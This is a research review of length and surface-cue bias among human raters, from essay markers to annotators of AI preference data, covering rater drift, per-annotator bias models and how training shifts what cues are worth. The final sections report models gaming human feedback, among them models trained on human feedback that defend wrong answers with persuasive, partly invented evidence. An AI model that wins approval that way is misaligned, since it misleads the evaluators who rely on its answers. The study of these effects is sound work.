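If an expert gives a short and a long essay the same score, but the long essay's score includes a bonus of *a* for length, then the long essay's true quality is lower by *a*. A student teacher who gives a length bonus of *b* will therefore score the long essay higher than the short one by *b* − *a*. In the experiment, this difference was −0.41. The result shows how the two groups differ, but not which of them is biased.

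| Experts' bonus for a long essay (a) | Student teachers' bonus (b) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41 |
| 0.20 | −0.21 |
| 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.60 | +0.19 |

All four rows would produce the same data. In the first, the experts are fair and the student teachers penalise length. In the third, the student teachers ignore length and the experts are biased towards it. In the last, both groups reward length, but the student teachers do so less.

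(Random errors in the experts' scores are an unlikely explanation. If long essays are better on average, a short essay with a score of 4 is more likely than a long one to have got there by luck. Student teachers who ignored length would then have scored the short ones slightly lower, not higher.)

Fleckenstein and colleagues prefer to see the experts' bonus as at least partly a fair heuristic. A writer needs space to develop an argument. Writing a lot in 30 minutes in a foreign language is also an achievement, and arguably part of what the test is meant to measure. The student teachers may not have allowed for this, because they were used to exams that gave students closer to 90 minutes. They may also have thought that writing in a foreign language was mainly about avoiding mistakes. A long text has room for more mistakes, which would explain why they were hardest on long, weak essays.

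But the same pattern would also appear if the experts were biased. Perhaps some long, poor essays deserved about 1.5, and the experts gave them a 2 because of their length. The student teachers gave these essays 1.49 on average. Fleckenstein and colleagues say that the experts' training for this type of essay included "a keen appreciation of text length". If the trainers overvalued length, the experts probably learned to do so too, as can happen with any frame-of-reference training.

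Fleckenstein and colleagues reply that inexperienced teachers are unlikely to be less biased than highly trained experts. This assumes that training and experience reduce the bias, which they themselves treat as an open question, and the two comparisons they cite suggest, if anything, the opposite. Experts could also be giving long essays a bonus that is only partly deserved, which would make the student teachers a little too harsh and the experts a little too generous.

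An outside measure of quality would help to decide. Attali wasn't testing this question, but he did compare markers' scores with two such measures, the test-takers' results on a test of reading and verbal reasoning and their scores on a second essay. The professionals' scores didn't match either measure significantly better than the newcomers' did. Professionals also scored the second essay, so if a shared liking for length had made a big difference, it should have given the professionals an advantage on that measure. The small differences did favour the professionals, but with groups of 14 and 16 markers they could easily be due to chance. Attali's results therefore give no clear sign that the professionals' closer attention to length helped them identify better writers, but they don't rule it out.

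### From essays to AI answers

The best excuse for rewarding length in essays doesn't apply to AI. When a 17-year-old writes 400 words of English in half an hour, the length is some evidence of fluency, but a language model can add another 200 words so easily that they aren't evidence of its ability. Essay markers are also assessing a person, while most evaluators of AI output only need to know whether the answer is any good.

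The other excuse is still partly valid, because an explanation or a piece of legal analysis can need space. Whether length is useful depends on the task, as it does in schools. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that a long essay may develop its argument fully, while a long e-mail may seem rambling. An evaluator who has learned to value length in AI-written reports could mistakenly favor long answers to questions that need only one line.

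The student teachers' dislike of long, weak essays probably won't carry over to AI answers. If it came from seeing mistakes pile up, it depended on those mistakes being easy to see. AI answers rarely contain spelling or grammar errors, and their factual errors look like correct statements, so a longer answer can contain more mistakes without looking any worse. This may be why student teachers marked down long, weak essays while Wu and Aji's crowd evaluators preferred long AI answers with major errors to short correct ones.

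Longer essays are also harder to score. In *Features of difficult-to-score essays*, Wolfe, Song and Jiao found that length and variety of vocabulary accounted for 25% of the variance in how easily raters matched expert scores. Evaluators of long AI answers may have similar difficulty, which would give them more reason to rely on a general impression.

Automatic essay-scoring systems are trained on human marks and can exaggerate the markers' preferences, much as reward models can. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite evidence that one such system gave length even more weight than human markers did.

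The problem of the biased standard carries over most directly. Developers often check annotators against experts, and the experts in Wu and Aji's study also preferred longer answers when the content was equally correct. If experts chose the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs of equally good answers, an annotator who always picks the longer answer would agree with them 70 times, while one who ignores length would agree only about 50 times. A developer who keeps only annotators who agree with the experts at least 60% of the time would then keep the biased annotator and drop the unbiased one.

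Experience can make essay markers rely more on surface features if they regularly receive feedback that rewards doing so. According to Attali, professional markers typically have to pass a short test before every shift, and supervisors compare some of their scores with agreed ones. If the agreed scores reward length, markers will probably learn to reward it too, and their recorded accuracy will steadily improve.

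Evaluators of AI have one advantage over essay markers, which is that some of their judgments can be checked against facts. A developer can look up whether two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and use questions like that to test whether expert annotators are biased too. An essay on whether good teachers need charm more than knowledge has no correct answer, so a marker's score for it can only be compared with other people's opinions or with indirect measures like Attali's.

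## Evidence from preference data and working annotators

Public datasets contain many thousands of preference labels from people who grade AI answers, but they rarely include how experienced each annotator was.

### How far the labels lean towards length

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, though length alone was a poor predictor of which answer was chosen.

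In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) looked for short written rules that could explain people's preferences. A rule favouring length reproduced 57.1% of human labels from Chatbot Arena and 57.7% from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Reward Bias Substitution* as an estimate of how strongly people favour length.

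An LLM proposed 400 candidate rules after seeing 1,000 pairs of answers. The researchers picked out the rules that looked like biases and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply them to about 13,000 pairs. One rule was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". The researchers did not count words, and GPT-4o-mini judged this rule relevant to about 97% of Arena and PRISM pairs. So many pairs are unlikely to have contained an overlong answer, so the model was probably picking the longer one most of the time.

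| Dataset | Pairs | Share where the rule applied | Agreement with people where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 648 | 80.4% | 52.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 5,115 | 97.1% | 57.1% |
| PRISM | 7,490 | 96.9% | 57.7% |

Choosing at random would give 50% agreement. The Arena figure is about ten standard errors above that and the PRISM figure about 13, so chance can't explain them, though it could explain the AlpacaEval figure. But the effect is small. Agreement would be 57.1% if people automatically picked the longer answer in one pair out of seven and ignored length in the rest. It would also be 57.1% if they ignored length completely and the longer answer was better slightly more often than the shorter one. Findeis and colleagues claim only a correlation.

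A rule favouring numbered lists agreed with people more often where it applied (62.3% for Arena and 71.6% for PRISM), but it applied to only 45.5% of Arena pairs and 17.7% of PRISM pairs. Such scores also depend on how the rules are applied. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same rules, an LLM judge and a majority vote among the rules, and found that they agreed only 73% of the time.

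An average of 57% also includes many pairs in which the answers have similar lengths. The lean is much stronger when they differ a lot. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes asks users to choose between two anonymous answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (Users could also declare a tie.)

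### Experts, graduates and beginners

Researchers can compare groups of annotators more fairly when everyone judges the same answers. The MultiPref dataset allows this, because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had another AI model decide which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, such as verbosity, and compared its decisions with the annotators' choices. They measured the match as

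strength = κ × share of pairs where the trait applied,

where κ is twice the rate of agreement minus 1. If a trait applied to every pair, 60% agreement would give a strength of 0.20. On Chatbot Arena, verbosity had a strength of 0.16, equivalent to 58% agreement and close to the earlier estimate.

The table shows the five traits on which MultiPref's annotators differed most. Each human group has two values because the researchers divided its judgments into two sets.

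| The preferred answer … | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts favoured verbose answers less than non-experts did, but only by about three percentage points of agreement. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler heuristics. But on four of the five traits, the experts' values are closer to zero than the non-experts' by a similar proportion, roughly an eighth to a sixth, which would also happen if the experts were just less consistent. Without a separate measure of which answers were better, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.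 The comparison also concerns expertise, and doesn't show whether either group had more practice at judging answers.

Scale AI reports that 88.6% of its users had at least some college education and only 5.1% had none beyond high school. (It also says that more than half hold "an advanced or professional degree", but the "professional" category includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job.) These users still preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers, so a college education evidently doesn't remove this preference. It may weaken the preference, but the report doesn't compare these users with less educated ones.

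Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, even when the analysis controlled for length, formatting and which models were competing. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. If so, waiting time is another surface cue, one that annotation guidelines probably don't mention.

Most of these users had very little practice at comparing answers. About 60% had made three or fewer comparisons, and users with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of the total. PRISM's 1,396 participants averaged about six conversations each. Votes like these mostly show how people judge answers when they are new to comparing them, although some of these people may have used chatbots for years.

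### Missing identities and histories

To see whether practice changes annotators, researchers need to know which labels came from the same person and in what order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters. The datasets also usually leave out what each rater saw earlier, how long they had been working and when they took breaks.

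MultiPref is one of the few public datasets that identify annotators. It has 227 of them, with an average of about 136 judgments each after removing ties. But identifying annotators doesn't reveal how much labeling they had done before. Someone's first label in a dataset might be their ten-thousandth for the same employer, and a researcher who counted them as a beginner would underestimate the effect of practice.

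Companies that run annotation projects may have better records, but they have reasons not to share them. Scale AI does not release the votes behind its ranking and reports results only for groups of at least 100 users. This protects users' privacy but prevents outsiders from following individuals over time.

Even retesting the same people may not show whether they have changed. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* rejudged their earlier pairs, but Yang and colleagues had altered those pairs first, so the results can't separate the effect of the alterations from any change in the lawyers.

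### Learning, fatigue and drift

Even complete records can be hard to interpret. Suppose the share of votes for the longer answer falls from 65% to 58% over six months. At least five processes could explain the drop.

| Process | How it could cause the fall | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Annotators check the content more | The change survives breaks, and overall accuracy rises on a fixed set of pairs |
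| Fatigue | Tired annotators choose more at random | The change grows during a session and fades after a rest |
| Drifting standards | Annotators develop a taste for short answers | The change survives breaks, but accuracy falls where the longer answer is right |
| Turnover | Annotators who like long answers leave | The change disappears among those who stayed |
| Changes in the models | Long answers contain more padding than before | The change disappears on pairs set aside at the start |

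Fatigue could also have the opposite effect, because checking takes effort and a tired annotator may rely more on length. In that case, learning and fatigue could hide each other. An extended version of the earlier regression can separate them by making the weight on length equal to

g + h·e + k·t,

where e is the number of judgments an annotator has ever made, in hundreds, and t is the number of hours since their last break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 2.0, h is −0.1 and k is 0.3. A new annotator who has just sat down gives length a weight of 2.0. After 1,000 judgments, the same annotator gives it a weight of 1.0 at the start of a session but 1.9 after three hours without a break. An employer who compared the first hour of the first day with the last hour of the last day would see almost no change and might conclude that the annotator had learned nothing.

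This is one reason to be careful with flat averages. Palermo found that, on average, raters of a school English test became neither more nor less accurate as scoring went on. Individual raters may not have changed, or some may have learned while others got tired.

If many annotators start labelling differently on the same day, they have probably received new instructions or started judging a new model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend checking whether shifts in the labels coincide with such events.

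### Could stress change what annotators prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on another kind of change, proposing that annotators under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. If so, experience under bad conditions would make annotators rely more on a warm tone. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan to test it, but no results yet.

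They argue that if a fraction f of labels comes from annotators under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the warmer answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With a fifth of labels affected and a δ of 15 percentage points, the warmer of two otherwise equal answers would win 53% of the time instead of 50%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the difference. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or δ.

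Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and the same kind of material may also change together. The paper uses a standard formula from survey research to show how much this would matter:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of raters, n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and ρ is 0.1, they provide about as much independent information as 48 raters. This is also a warning for studies of experience. If most of the experienced annotators work for one company and most of the beginners for another, a difference between the companies could easily look like an effect of experience.

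Most of the evidence that annotators work under strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people repeatedly see violent or abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. Their most relevant prediction is that the preference for validation grows the longer annotators are exposed to such material. Testing this requires records that only companies hold. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

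### A bias term for each annotator

A different approach is to estimate how much each annotator favours a cue. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this while training a language model. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference labels without a separate reward model, and add a number θ for each annotator:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ·d)

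Here r is the quality of an answer, and d is 1 if only A has the cue, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise. An answer has the length cue if it contains at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. In MultiPref, these longer answers won about 73% of the votes that weren't ties.

The method can recover individual biases when there are enough judgments. The researchers simulated 60 annotators with known biases towards names that suggested a particular gender or race, and each annotator made a few hundred judgments. The estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98.

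But the labels show only how annotators' biases compare with each other. Suppose three annotators have biases of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 towards long answers, and length adds nothing to quality. They would cast the same votes if their biases were 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and long answers deserved a bonus of 0.5. An employer could learn that the third annotator likes length more than the first does, but not whether either likes it too much. Essay research has the same problem when it uses experts' scores as the standard.

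Training with ordinary DPO on MultiPref lengthened a small model's answers by an average of 96 tokens and a larger model's by 68. The new method removed about half of the increase, and a single bias term shared by all annotators worked about as well as a separate term for each. Developers who only want to correct for length may therefore have little reason to track individual annotators. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since longer answers are sometimes better.

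The method treats each person's bias as fixed, but researchers could use it to study change by treating the same annotator in January and June as two people. Ferrara and colleagues prove that differences between annotators can be determined as long as a chain of shared comparisons connects them. Some pairs of answers would therefore have to appear in both months. Otherwise, a change in everyone's taste would look the same as a change in the value of length.

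### How training changes what a cue is worth

Annotators' preferences change how models write, so a cue can become a less reliable sign of quality once models are rewarded for it. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight bias towards longer responses in preference data.

Length becomes a less valid cue when the amount of padding varies between answers for reasons unrelated to quality. If training instead added 96 tokens to every answer, the same answer in each pair would still be longer, and length would predict quality as well as before.

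In a simplified example, an answer's length is the sum of useful detail and padding. Detail matches quality perfectly and has a standard deviation of 100 words, while padding is independent of quality. If both are normally distributed, the chance that the longer of two answers is better depends on how much padding varies.

| Standard deviation of padding | Chance that the longer answer is better |
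|---|---|
| 50 words | 85% |
| 100 words | 75% |
| 200 words | 65% |

If the longer answer is better in 85% of early comparisons but only 65% of later ones, an evaluator who always picks it would become less accurate without changing strategy. This drop could easily be mistaken for fatigue or carelessness. Another evaluator might gradually learn to check the content and stay at 85% accuracy throughout, which would look like no learning.

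Developers can produce large differences in such cues. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena tested an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the released one. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis et al.) compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts. The Arena version was more verbose in nearly every pair (strength 0.97), and it used more bold text and a more enthusiastic tone almost as consistently. Voters who took length as a sign of capability would have been responding partly to Meta's choice of version.

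Lamparth and colleagues directly measured a loss of validity in another cue, the confidence a model states in its answers. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and, in some runs, subtracted points for length. Under the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, but average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than an incorrect one dropped from 72% to 65%, so anyone who judged the answers by their stated confidence would have become less accurate.

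Training without the penalty did not have this effect, so optimizing for a reward doesn't always make confidence a worse cue. The runs were short and used one small model, but the result suggests that correcting one cue can make another less reliable. Ferrara and colleagues saw something similar with an existing length penalty at its published strength. A small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but after adjusting for length, 70% contained formatting such as headings and lists, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. An evaluator who had learned to distrust long answers would gain little from that here, and might still be impressed by the formatting.

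Even evaluators who look at the evidence in an answer may become less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or selective. People approved of the models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be right.
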